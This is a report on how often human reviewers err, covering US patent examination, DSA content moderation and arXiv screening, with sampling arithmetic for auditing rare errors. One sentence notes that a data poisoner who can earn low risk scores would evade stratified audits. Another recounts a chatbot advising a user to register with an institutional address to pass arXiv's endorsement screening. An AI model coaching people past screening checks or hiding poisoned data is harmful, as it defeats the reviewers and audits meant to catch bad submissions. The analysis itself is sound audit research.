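Citations by later patents gave weaker support. They rose over the first promotions and then fell, and at GS-14 they weren't reliably lower than at GS-7.

*Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, a later set of slides by Frakes and Wasserman, provides better evidence on validity. They took about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, and checked whether the offices there allowed the same inventions. The foreign allowance rate was 7 points lower when the US examiner was senior (GS-14) than when the examiner was junior (GS-7). Examiners abroad apply somewhat different law, but they also assess novelty and obviousness, and they have no stake in the US examiner's workload. The lower rate abroad makes it hard to argue that senior examiners were merely correcting their juniors' excessive strictness.

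### How many decisions are wrong?

The promotion study estimates how errors change with the time examiners have, but not the overall error rate. Published figures for that rate range from a few per cent to about 40%, largely because they measure different things. The lowest come from the office's own audits and from *Patent Quality in the United States*, a policy report for the Sunwater Institute by Harutyunyan, Chervenak and colleagues (2024). The highest comes from the courts, and GAO takes it from Allison, Lemley and Schwartz (2015).

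| Estimate | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 92–98% correct | Audited office actions that comply with one legal requirement, taken separately, in fiscal 2023 | GAO |
| 84% correct | Audited office actions that comply with all four requirements at once, in fiscal 2023 | GAO |
| 7–8% wrong | Audited allowances that contain an error | Harutyunyan and colleagues |
| 7% wrong | Granted claims that a statistical model classes as invalid | Harutyunyan and colleagues |
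| About 40% invalid | Patents that courts found invalid, among those that someone litigated | GAO |

The first two rows describe the same audits. An office action fails overall if it fails on any of the four requirements. If errors on these were independent, the overall compliance rate would be the product of the four rates, or 82%, which is close to the 84% that auditors found. The 16% that failed is not the share of bad patents, because many office actions are rejections, and the audits count mistaken rejections as errors too. An applicant may also get a mistake corrected in a later round.

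The 7–8% figure comes closer to the share of wrong grants, because it covers only decisions to allow every claim. The 7% figure comes from a model by Matcham and Schankerman, who also co-wrote the Sunwater report. For about 980,000 applications from 2011 to 2013, they used software to measure how closely the wording of each claim resembled earlier patent claims. They then inferred the office's threshold for novelty and obviousness from the decisions of the examiners who seemed most committed to applying it. This approach can't detect prior art that exists only in a journal, or mistakes that even the most committed examiners make. It also counts invalid claims rather than patents that contain them. If 7% of claims were invalid and errors were independent, about 20% of patents with three claims would contain at least one invalid claim.

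The same model classes 18% of abandoned claims as valid, and Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that the office wrongly rejects more often than it wrongly grants. The two percentages also allow a rough estimate of misses and false alarms. If the office grants 68% of claims, the rate Frakes and Wasserman found for applications, then of every 1,000 claims it would grant 680, about 48 of them invalid, and 320 would be abandoned, about 58 of them valid. Examiners would miss 48 of 310 invalid claims, or 15%, and raise false alarms on 58 of 690 valid ones, or 8%. These rates are respectable for a difficult task, but examiners spend about 20 hours on an application, and nearly a third of the claims would be invalid. A reviewer of training data usually has far less time and may be looking for something much rarer.

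The 40% figure isn't representative of all patents. Defendants often pay for a licence when a patent looks strong and go to court when it looks weak, and many disputes settle before a judge decides. Challengers take fewer than 1% of patents to the patent office's appeal board. The board fully or partly invalidated about a third of the patents in proceedings that ended in fiscal 2023, but those patents aren't representative either.

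Court cases and board proceedings expose errors that an audit is likely to miss. The office studied its board's decisions against patents and found that 93% of the grounds relied on at least one document the original examiner hadn't considered. Parties to a dispute can pay for much longer searches than an examiner can make. An auditor who also misses the decisive document will record the grant as correct, so the audit figure for wrong grants is probably too low.

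Evidence from the European Patent Office is older and doesn't settle whether time pressure causes errors there. Harutyunyan and colleagues summarise work by de Rassenfosse and colleagues (2021), who traced 408,133 inventions through at least two of the five largest patent offices, using applications from 2000 to 2006. When one office grants a patent and another refuses it, either their standards differ or one of them has made a mistake. De Rassenfosse and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how often each was true. Measured against its own standard, the European office wrongly granted patents more often than the US office did. This may be because the European standard is stricter and so harder to meet consistently. The comparison didn't include examiners' hours.

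### How a quality score can flatter

The patent office also scores individual examiners, and here GAO found a basic mistake in the arithmetic. Supervisors are supposed to review at least two office actions per examiner each quarter, or eight a year. The office then divides the number of reviewed actions with a clear error by all the actions the examiner issued, whether or not anyone reviewed them. An examiner issues about 140 actions a year, so one with an error in every reviewed action scores

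$$\frac{8}{140} = 5.7\%$$

and passes, because the limit is 6.49%. Among the actions that the supervisor actually read, the error rate is 100%.

This formula treats every unreviewed action as correct. To fail an examiner with average output, a supervisor would have to review ten actions and find an error in every one, but fewer than 20% of examiners received ten or more reviews in a year. A supervisor could also raise a whole team's scores by reviewing less.

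Other rules also raise the score. Supervisors don't have to choose actions at random, and one examiner told GAO that the supervisor let examiners pick which actions to submit. Supervisors can leave an error out of the score and handle it through coaching. An office action with five errors counts the same as an action with one. In fiscal 2023, about 84% of examiners received one of the top two quality ratings, which are meant for unusually good or rare performance.

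The office-wide compliance figures are more trustworthy, because they come from a separate audit team that reviews a random sample of about 12,000 office actions a year, or 1% of the total. But managers can reopen a finished audit. GAO found that managers had changed the results of 41 audits between fiscal 2021 and May 2024 for reasons other than technical mistakes, and 39 of those changes turned a failure into a pass. The formal record contained no explanation for 30 of the 41 changes.

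These changes had almost no effect on the published rates. Auditors reviewed roughly 44,000 actions in that period, so 41 changes could move the overall rate by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point. A more serious weakness is that managers seldom recheck audits that found no error. Office policy generally prevents them from raising new problems once the examiner's department has seen the audit, and departments have little reason to report errors that would lower their own figures. The existing checks can't show whether auditors are passing actions that contain errors. If auditors wrongly passed 5% of the roughly 10,000 actions they cleared in fiscal 2023, the true error rate would be about 21% rather than the recorded 16.5%.

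The office agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, including random or otherwise sound selection for supervisors' reviews and regular rechecks of audits that found no error. It said it had begun testing such rechecks before the investigation. In its defense, it also said that output and quality now each count for 30% of an examiner's appraisal, and that more than 500 examiners have faced action over unacceptable quality since fiscal 2021, of whom more than 400 left. Some examiners do therefore face consequences for poor work, but a formula that passes an examiner with eight errors in eight reviews can't reliably identify weak examiners. GAO stressed that it hadn't independently judged the quality of patents.

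### What happened when examiners got more time

In its reply, the office pointed to a reform that seems to bear directly on the effect of time. After a 2019 review, it raised examination time by about 9% on average, and the new allowances were in full use from the start of fiscal 2020. Auditors found an error in 2,708 of 12,012 office actions that year (22.5%) and in 1,984 of 12,027 in fiscal 2023 (16.5%).

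This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the office measured improvement from fiscal 2020, which was already the first year with the extra time. A proper before-and-after comparison would start earlier. Harutyunyan and colleagues report that error rates for novelty, obviousness and disclosure rose steadily from 2017 to 2020 and began to fall only afterwards, so the office's baseline was a peak. The office also introduced new appraisal rules and search tools during the same years. More time may well have helped, perhaps with a delay, but GAO found that the office hadn't rigorously evaluated the effect.

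The office also argued that examiners have enough time because more than 45% of them exceeded 103% of their output goal in fiscal 2023, and fewer than 6% fell below 88%. But examiners can also meet the goal by shortening their searches, so we can't tell from these figures whether they had enough time or rushed.

### Is thorough examination worth its cost?

Even if more time would prevent errors, the office might be right not to pay for it. In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001), the legal scholar Mark Lemley argued that most patents never matter commercially and never reach a court, so careful examination of every application would mostly go to patents whose validity nobody will question. He considered it cheaper to examine quickly and let courts look closely at the few patents that people dispute.

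Lemley had to guess some of the numbers. According to Frakes and Wasserman, he assumed that doubling examination time would reduce the number of patents and litigation costs by 10% each, and would double what applicants pay their lawyers. They replaced these guesses with estimates from 3.9 million applications between 2001 and 2017, again by following examiners through promotions. An application handled by a GS-14 examiner led to 1.78 times as much litigation as one handled by a GS-7 examiner. They estimated from such differences that doubling every examiner's time would reduce the number of patents by 27% and litigation costs by 44%.

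Doubling examination hours for about 430,000 applications a year would add $660 million in payroll and related expenses. It would save $491 million in court costs and $112 million in challenges before the office's appeal board, after discounting savings that arrive years later. Applicants would also save $301 million in lawyers' fees, because more thorough examiners settle applications in fewer rounds. The savings would total $904 million, which is $244 million more than the cost.

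The result depends heavily on the saving in lawyers' fees. In a cautious version, Frakes and Wasserman set that saving to zero, and the remaining $603 million is less than the cost. The litigation estimate is also uncertain, ranging from $432 million to $2.3 billion a year before discounting, depending on how much money is at stake in a typical case. Their totals exclude several likely benefits, such as lower prices and fewer obstacles to later inventions, as well as the harm from any good applications that more thorough examiners would wrongly reject. Their figures refute Lemley's specific assumptions but are only moderately strong evidence for doubling everyone's time. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that larger increases for senior examiners might be better than the same increase for all.

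Lemley's argument is harder to apply to training data because no rival has a reason to re-examine a harmful example later. A developer can still reasonably give most items little attention, but it would have to work out for itself which ones deserve more.

### The backlog since 2025

The number of applications waiting for a first office action peaked at 837,928 in January 2025. *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, the director's testimony to Congress (Squires, 2026), reports that it fell to 788,229 by the end of fiscal 2025 in September. That is about 20 months' worth of new applications. USPTO (2026) announced that the backlog was down to 776,995 by 6 April 2026 and that, for the first time in nearly a decade, examiners had issued more first actions within a fiscal year than the office had received new applications. The target for the end of September 2026 was about 688,000,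 which would have required cutting the backlog by another 89,000 in under six months.

The average time applicants waited for a first office action rose at first, from 20.5 months in January 2025 to 22.2 months in February 2026. Squires explains that the office was deliberately working through its oldest applications. The average covers applications that have just received one, so it rises when many of those are old, even while the backlog shrinks.

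Much less is known about what happened to quality. USPTO said it had exceeded all its compliance targets for the fiscal year while the backlog fell, but the announcement gave no error rates. The targets that GAO examined covered each of the four legal requirements separately, and the office had no target for actions that meet all four. Compliance audits can also miss prior art that the examiner missed, and this is the kind of error that hurried searches are most likely to cause.

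Technology may have allowed examiners to work faster without searching less. Since July 2025 the office has required them to use AI search tools on every application, and Squires credits AI with an increase in the foreign prior art that examiners put on record. But in the office's fiscal 2023 surveys, examiners said that their AI tools at the time made the work slower and weren't yet useful. Repeating the promotion study on applications from 2025 and 2026 would test this better than the compliance targets do, but the renewals, foreign decisions and lawsuits it would need take years to accumulate.

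## How often do content moderators err, and how can it be measured?

Content moderators decide far more cases than patent examiners. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report on those decisions every six months in a common format. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the reports must include the amount of content taken down, the languages that moderators know and the error rate of automated moderation. The first reports in this format came out in February 2026, and the second in August.

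The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of accuracy" for their automated systems, but not how often their human moderators err. Outsiders therefore have to judge human moderators from appeals and from figures that combine human and automated decisions. Max Davy, a former trust and safety data scientist, criticises this gap in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. In 2019, a group of experts whom Facebook had commissioned asked it to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions.

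### What the platforms report

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight platforms gave for their automated systems in the second half of 2025. Most look excellent, but they are hard to compare because the platforms evidently tested their systems on very different material.

The figures themselves reveal this. If $A$ is accuracy, $q$ precision, $r$ recall and $p$ the share of violating items in the test, then

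$$1 - A = p\left[(1-r) + \frac{r(1-q)}{q}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets covers misses and the second covers false alarms. Solving for $p$ gives the last column of the table.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
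| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 75% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

YouTube's system caught 3 in every 2,000 violations, yet its accuracy was 98.9%, because violations were apparently rare in its test. TikTok's recall is much higher, but nearly everything in its test seems to have broken the rules. Its recall is therefore probably a measure of how often the system recognises violations among known or suspected ones, and a poor guide to how many it finds among all uploads. Snapchat's numbers can't all describe one set of items, since a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% would put accuracy at 89% or more. They may be averages over several systems or countries, as could the numbers in other rows, so the last column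 is only a rough guide.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) warned in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the Act doesn't specify the test data or who decides the correct answers, so each platform can choose whatever makes it look best.

Even simple counts of moderation decisions can be unreliable. Platforms publish totals in their own reports and must also send a record of each decision to a public database, so the two totals should match. Trujillo and colleagues compared them for actions that platforms took on their own initiative against violations of their terms, excluding ads. YouTube reported 29.95 million such actions, but the database contained only 0.17 million. X reported 20.87 million and sent no records of them. Facebook's two totals differed by only about 7%.

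Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also publishes a precision figure that covers people and machines together. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes the method, an *audit sample* in which staff rejudge a random selection of items that Meta has already acted on. Two people may judge the same item, with a third to break ties. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a precision of just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram for that quarter, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026.

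Meta also reports the 2025 mistakes as less than 0.1% of all content. That figure is small mainly because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post, and it excludes violations that stayed online.

The 90% covers the whole world, while the 96% that Facebook reported for its automated systems covers only the EU, and the two samples may contain different kinds of items. The gap between the figures therefore doesn't show that human moderators are less precise than the automated systems. Human precision could be higher or lower than either figure.

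An average error rate can also hide a short failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a very brief period in late 2025 when a bug more than doubled the number of false alarms, though the rate of mistakes otherwise held steady. If a similar lapse happened on the day someone copied a website for training data, it would do more damage than the average suggests.

### What an overturn rate means

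The *overturn rate* is the share of appealed decisions that are reversed. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

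This would be the error rate of all decisions only if people appealed right and wrong decisions equally often. Suppose a share $e$ of decisions is wrong, and users appeal wrong decisions with probability $a$ and correct ones with probability $b$. If every appeal reaches the right answer,

$$\text{overturn rate} = \frac{ea}{ea + (1-e)b}$$

The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, can't by itself show how often moderators err, because it also depends on which decisions users appeal. If 5% of decisions are wrong, and users appeal 40% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, the overturn rate is about 30%. It is also 30% if 30% of decisions are wrong and users appeal at random.

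The range is wide for Facebook. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the first half of 2025, before the common format. Facebook removed 23.8 million items in the EU, excluding ads and Marketplace listings. Users complained about 2.25 million removals, and Facebook restored 786,034 items, which is 35% of complaints but only 3.3% of removals. These shares are approximate because some complaints and restorations concern removals from earlier periods. The error rate was about 3% if users complained about every wrong removal, and about 35% if uncontested removals were wrong as often as contested ones. Meta's sampled estimate of about 10% falls between the two, although it is a worldwide figure for a later quarter.

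Two categories in the same report show how overturn rates can mislead. Users appealed 2.6% of removals under Facebook's cybersecurity rules, and Facebook reversed 94% of those. They appealed 21% of removals for hateful conduct, and Facebook reversed 12% of those. Facebook restored 2.5% of what it had removed in each category, even though the overturn rates alone make the cybersecurity decisions look very poor and the hateful conduct decisions fairly sound.

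Meta notes that some of the content it restores was not removed by mistake, and that some errors never lead to a restoration.

Changes in appeals over time are a little more informative. Davy looks at late 2024, when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled within a quarter to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. That suggests Meta was removing more acceptable material, though nobody outside the company could say how much more without a sample of the removals.

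### Disputes before an independent body

Appeals Centre Europe is one of the outside bodies that hear disputes under the Act. It re-examines decisions free of charge for people and organisations in the EU, but its rulings don't bind the platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the centre received more than 24,000 disputes and decided 10,285.

The Centre's staff could see and judge the content in only 2,907 of these cases. They disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them, or 59%. The rate was 52% for content that platforms had removed, 63% for content they had left up and 35% for suspended accounts. In the other 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply the content and the Centre ruled for the user by default. Including those default rulings would raise the overturn rate to 88%, but they don't measure how well anyone had moderated.

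A case enters the 59% only if somebody noticed the decision and cared enough to dispute it and, in most cases, the platform then provided the content. Each condition can change the mix of cases. The effect is probably largest for suspended accounts, where the Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes and decided fewer than 150 based on the content.

Almost half of the cases the Centre could review concerned hate speech that platforms had left online, and the Centre disagreed with the platforms in 70% of those cases. Many of these disputes came from campaign groups. Three organisations that work against hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and the Centre sided with them in 68%. Another group submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram around a single football match, and the Centre overturned Instagram's decision in all 20 cases it had reviewed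 by the time of the report.

These groups search for posts that break the rules, and some do so to document a platform's failings. They would find many such posts even on a large platform that caught 99% of violations, because the remaining 1% would still be a large number. Their cases are good evidence that clear violations stay up after someone has reported them, and they show which kinds moderators tend to miss. They can't be used to calculate the error rate across all decisions, because that would also require counting the harmless posts that moderators correctly left alone, which nobody disputes.

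Facebook reports that in the first half of 2025, users complained 1.94 million times that it had left up ordinary content they had reported. Facebook then removed 190,252 items, about 10%. When Appeals Centre Europe reviewed content that Facebook had left up, it disagreed with Facebook in 55% of cases. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often Facebook wrongly leaves content up, because Facebook was judging its own decisions and the Centre reviewed a much smaller and more carefully chosen set.

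### Why recall costs so much to estimate

A random audit sample avoids the bias in appeals. Auditors estimate precision by judging a sample of rejected items. To estimate recall, they also need to know how many bad items reviewers accepted, and those are scattered among a much larger number of good ones.

Suppose a share $p$ of the items in a pile are errors, and an auditor reads $n$ items chosen at random. The standard error of the estimated share, which is its typical distance from the truth, is

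$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An error of one percentage point is harmless when $p$ is 50% and useless when $p$ is 0.1%, so it makes sense to divide the standard error by $p$. The result is called the coefficient of variation, or $CV$:

$$CV = \frac{SE}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

Squaring both sides and solving for $n$ gives the number of items to read:

$$n = \frac{1-p}{p \times CV^2}$$

If one rejection in ten is wrong, auditors need to check 900 rejections to estimate that share with a relative error of 10%. If one accepted item in 1,000 is bad, they need to check 99,900 accepted items for the same relative error. The two samples contain about 90 and 100 errors. Auditors therefore need to find roughly 100 errors for this level of precision, which means reading more items when errors are rarer.

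Reviewing 99,900 items would take 194 hours at seven seconds per item, the pace of the *DreamRealm* annotators. At five minutes per item, it would take about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work for one person. An organisation that wanted separate estimates for ten languages would need ten samples of this size.

The result is still not very precise. A relative error of 10%, the target that Wei and colleagues use, means a 95% confidence interval of about 20% either way. Suppose a site receives a million contributions and its reviewers reject 1,000, of which 900 are bad. If one in 1,000 accepted items is also bad, the reviewers missed 999, and recall is 900 out of 1,899, or 47%. After reading a tenth of everything on the site, the auditors could say only that recall was probably between 43% and 53%.

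The number of comments that must be reviewed falls quickly as violations become more common. Wei and colleagues ran a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter classified 95% of all comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. Toxic comments made up 4.1% of those it let through, so by the formula above, reviewing about 2,300 of those comments would be enough to estimate that rate with a relative error of 10%.

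### Sampling where the errors are likely to be

Auditors can read fewer items by sampling more heavily where they expect errors. In *stratified sampling*, a program gives every accepted item a risk score and groups the items by score. Auditors read a random sample from each group, then estimate the overall error rate by averaging the groups' error rates, weighted by group size. If the program scores items badly, auditors have to read more of them to get an equally precise estimate, but the estimate stays unbiased because people still judge the sampled items and each group is weighted correctly.

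For the smallest standard error, the number of items to read in a group should be proportional to

$$W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

where $W_h$ is the group's share of all items and $p_h$ is its error rate. Auditors don't know $p_h$ beforehand, so Wei and colleagues recommend estimating it from a small pilot sample in each group. On the news comments, their best version needed up to half as many labels as simple random sampling. The worst versions saved nothing, partly because dividing the comments into too many groups used up labels on pilots.

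Suppose again that one accepted item in 1,000 is bad, and that a scoring program can put half of the bad items into the riskiest 1%. In that group, one item in 20 is bad. By the formula, the required sample is then about 5,300 items from the risky group and 54,300 from the rest, or about 60,000 in total instead of 99,900. If the program could put 80% of the bad items into the riskiest 1%, about 28,000 would be enough.

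Reviewers still mostly read items that look safe, because the bad items among them are even rarer than before. A poisoner who knows how to get a low risk score would put more bad items in this group, which would reduce the amount of reading saved.

Auditors make mistakes too, and a larger sample doesn't correct them. Suppose they catch 90% of the bad items in a sample but also wrongly flag 2 in every 1,000 good ones. If one item in 1,000 is bad, they will report 2.9 per 1,000, almost three times the true rate. The wrong flags are fairly easy to correct, since auditors flag only about 290 of 99,900 items and several experts can recheck those. The bad items that auditors miss are harder to find, and the prevalence effect makes misses more likely.

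### Errors, vague rules and honest disagreement

Meta's estimate of the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by roughly half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new procedures, which changed how people labelled the samples. If the training did improve the labelling, the earlier estimates were too low.

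In some disputed decisions, a person or program has simply misapplied a clear rule. In December 2025, for example, a Czech photographer complained to Appeals Centre Europe that Facebook had removed an artistic nude. Meta's rules require nipples to be covered, and the photographer had blurred them. The Centre overturned the removal, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

Hate speech is harder to judge, even for specialists. In late 2025, expert organisations reported suspected illegal hate speech to five platforms as a test. According to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), every platform except X considered a significant share of these notices disputed or mistaken. Many of the mistaken notices seem to have been sent through the wrong channel, so that share overstates how often experts and platforms disagreed about what counts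 as hate speech.

Appeals Centre Europe issued more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three campaign groups but knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. Platforms had rejected the others or not answered. Some may have been stubborn or slow, and some may sincerely read their own rules differently. An overturned decision shows that two reviewers disagreed, and calling it an error assumes that the later reviewer is right.

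The dataset of news comments that Wei and colleagues used hides such differences. At least ten people judged each comment, and it counted as toxic if at least half of them said so. Accepting a comment that six out of ten people called toxic therefore counts as a miss, just as it would if all ten had called it toxic. Meta's tie-breaking vote likewise turns a split decision into a single label.

Having several moderators judge the same items independently would reveal the splits, but simple percentages of agreement are misleading when bad items are rare. Suppose two moderators each reject 2% of items and agree on half of their rejections. They give the same answer on 98% of items, which sounds almost perfect. But two people who each rejected 2% at random would agree on 96%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

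$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

The two moderators have a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When one of them rejects an item, the other is as likely to accept it as to reject it.

To learn why moderators differ when kappa is low, an organisation could ask experts to review the disputed items slowly, with the written rule in front of them. If the experts agree with each other, the moderator who differed from them probably made a mistake, and more time or training may help. If the experts stay divided, the rule is too vague or people disagree about what it should forbid, and more careful moderators would still give different answers. Davy recounts that Facebook hesitated to publish accuracy figures in 2019 because ambiguous cases would complicate them. It could have reported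 the clear and ambiguous cases separately.

### Speed, staffing and accuracy

The published figures can't show whether hurried moderators make more mistakes. Platforms disclose several measures of speed, but these describe how long users wait rather than how long moderators spend on each decision. On Facebook and Instagram, the median time to decide a complaint in the first half of 2025 was 0.9 hours, but a complaint may have spent most of that time in a queue. The hate speech test likewise measured whether platforms reviewed most notices within 24 hours, which they could do even if moderators only glanced at each notice.

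TikTok cut its moderators for the EU by 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). That leaves one moderator for about 50,000 monthly users. The cut is large enough to be a useful test of how staffing affects quality, though it doesn't necessarily mean that each moderator has less time per item, since machines may have taken over much of the work. To measure the effect on quality, as Frakes and Wasserman did with patent examiners, researchers would need to know how long moderators spent on each item and what random audits of their decisions found, both before and after the cut. The Act doesn't require TikTok to publish either kind of data.

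## What happens when submissions outrun volunteer reviewers?

A social media company can hire more moderators when people post more, but preprint servers, conferences and open-source projects depend largely on volunteers, who have other jobs and can stop whenever they like. AI tools have made papers and code much quicker to write since 2023, and these volunteers now have far more of both to review.

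### How arXiv screens papers

arXiv is the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, and holds nearly three million manuscripts. Someone who submits to a field for the first time needs an *endorsement*, which confirms that they belong to the scientific community. An established author in the field can give one, and arXiv grants some automatically. According to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page, a mathematician may qualify automatically with an institutional email address and a paper that a co-author has already submitted. Software flags suspicious manuscripts, and volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in the field assess submissions. They can move a paper to another category, hold it for a closer look or decline it. Authors can appeal, but they get no feedback on the paper.

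Moderators judge whether a paper looks like original research that others in the field would want to read. This isn't peer review, and moderators aren't expected to verify proofs or rerun experiments. Singh (2025), who interviewed arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, describes how a moderator who knew the field would skim 10 to 15 abstracts a day for signs that an author didn't know the existing literature.

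That worked because fluent, well-referenced prose used to take effort and some knowledge of the subject. Now a language model can write it for anyone. Ginsparg told Singh that the abstract and even individual paragraphs of a worthless paper may look reasonable, and that the gaps appear only when someone tries to follow the logic. Because bad papers now look more like good ones at a glance, a moderator who spends no more time on each paper than before will miss more bad ones, reject more good ones, or both.

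### Submissions and rejections since 2023

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to its own counts in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years and again over the next two. Most of the recent growth came in the second of those two years, since Singh reports about 26,000 submissions for September 2025. The papers submitted in September 2026 led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

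Rejection rates had long been low and stable, but Singh reports that they have climbed sharply since 2023. Ginsparg attributes the surge mainly to new submitters rather than to established authors who have lowered their standards. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the number of papers held for closer review had risen even faster than rejections. Each held paper takes staff and moderator time, even if arXiv eventually accepts it.

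Moderators can reject a growing share of submissions and still let more bad papers through. Suppose they catch 80% of bad papers and never reject a good one. If the share of bad papers rises from 5% to 20%, the rejection rate goes from 4% to 16%, which looks like much stricter screening. But bad papers also rise from 1% of accepted papers to nearly 5%. If submissions also double, from 20,000 a month to 40,000, the number of bad papers accepted rises from 200 a month to 1,600.

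There is some direct evidence that reviewers miss problems. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* cites a study by Zhenyue Zhao and others, including Ginsparg, that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers already online. Checking whether a cited paper exists is easier than checking a proof, but it takes longer than skimming an abstract.

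### Four rules in a year

arXiv first restricted two types of paper that are especially easy to generate. In *Attention Authors* (2025), published on 31 October, it announced that computer scientists could post review articles, which survey existing work, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. The computer science section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, according to 404 Media, and arXiv blamed generative AI for making papers without new results so easy to write. The Decoder reports that many were little more than annotated bibliographies. Officially arXiv had never accepted either type, but moderators had let some through at their discretion. The rule spares them that judgement and leaves it to peer reviewers elsewhere.

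In January 2026, arXiv stopped endorsing newcomers based on an institutional email address alone, to stem a growing number of fraudulent submissions. A newcomer without an earlier co-authored paper now needs an established author to vouch for them. An institutional address had become weak evidence of a newcomer's credentials, partly because alumni and hospital staff often have one too, and partly because chatbots recommend using one. Singh recounts how Ginsparg's son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, it had produced a professional-looking paper, suggested arXiv and advised registering with an institutional address.

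In May 2026, arXiv announced one-year suspensions for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it. A suspension requires incontrovertible evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover chatbot note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, argued that such a mistake makes the whole paper untrustworthy, heise reports. According to techyes, a moderator must document the problem, the section chair must confirm it, and authors can appeal. After the suspension, arXiv may require an author's next papers to pass peer review first. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that this requirement usually ends after three such papers.

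Such a high standard of proof should keep false alarms rare, but it also lets more generated papers through. Authors who read their generated paper once and delete the chatbot's notes have removed the evidence that is easiest to find, even if the argument is still worthless. Sigurðsson also said detection tools soon go out of date, because AI models improve and submitters adapt to arXiv's measures.

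The fourth rule is October's limit of two new papers a month. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Moderators could already limit unusually prolific submitters at their discretion. Dietterich told Gault (2026) that a fairly small group of authors was submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, so good papers could wait for days or weeks. According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), papers in all subjects count towards the limit, including rejected ones, but a paper that a co-author submits doesn't. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large research groups to get around the limit by taking turns.

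arXiv received 42,152 papers in October, a new record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September. Growth over the previous twelve months averaged just under 4% a month, so the limit had no obvious effect on the total. One month is a short test, and submissions may vary with the academic calendar. If arXiv enforced the limit throughout, at least 21,076 different people must have submitted papers that month, so most papers probably came from people who were never far above the limit. It could still have freed moderators from the few who were. To find out, arXiv would have to publish how long papers wait and how moderators spend their time.

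The three earlier rules didn't stop the growth either. Submissions rose by about 55% between September 2025 and September 2026, although they might have risen faster without the rules.

### Newcomers and the cost of closing the door

An independent researcher argues in *Open Letter* (2026) that the endorsement requirement disadvantages people without academic connections. The researcher proposed that arXiv hold these people's papers provisionally and review them itself. arXiv replied that it couldn't make exceptions, even after the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. The proposal would be fairer to good authors without contacts, but it would give moderators more to read from the group Ginsparg holds mainly responsible for the surge.

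Endorsement may well be efficient if a much larger share of newcomers' papers are bad, but the good papers it blocks are hard to count. A good researcher who can't find an endorser never submits, so there is no rejection for arXiv to record or for anyone to overturn. The rejection rate could even fall while the number of good papers lost this way rises.

A different objection, from Avasthi (2026), is that the monthly limit ties how much research reaches the public to how much time moderators have, even though AI may allow some scientists to produce good results much faster. The limit delays someone with three sound papers in a month, however good the papers are.

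AI developers can't rely on these rules to keep weak papers out of their data. arXiv suggests that people who fail to get an endorsement post their work on their own websites. A web crawler may copy it from there without anyone having screened it.

### SocArXiv

SocArXiv, a smaller server for the social sciences, has also become busier and stricter. It accepted 3,162 new papers in 2025, 20% more than in 2024. In the 30 days to 16 February 2026 it accepted 355, an annual pace of about 4,300. Revisions now go through the same queue, and moderators approved new versions of 99 existing papers in those 30 days.

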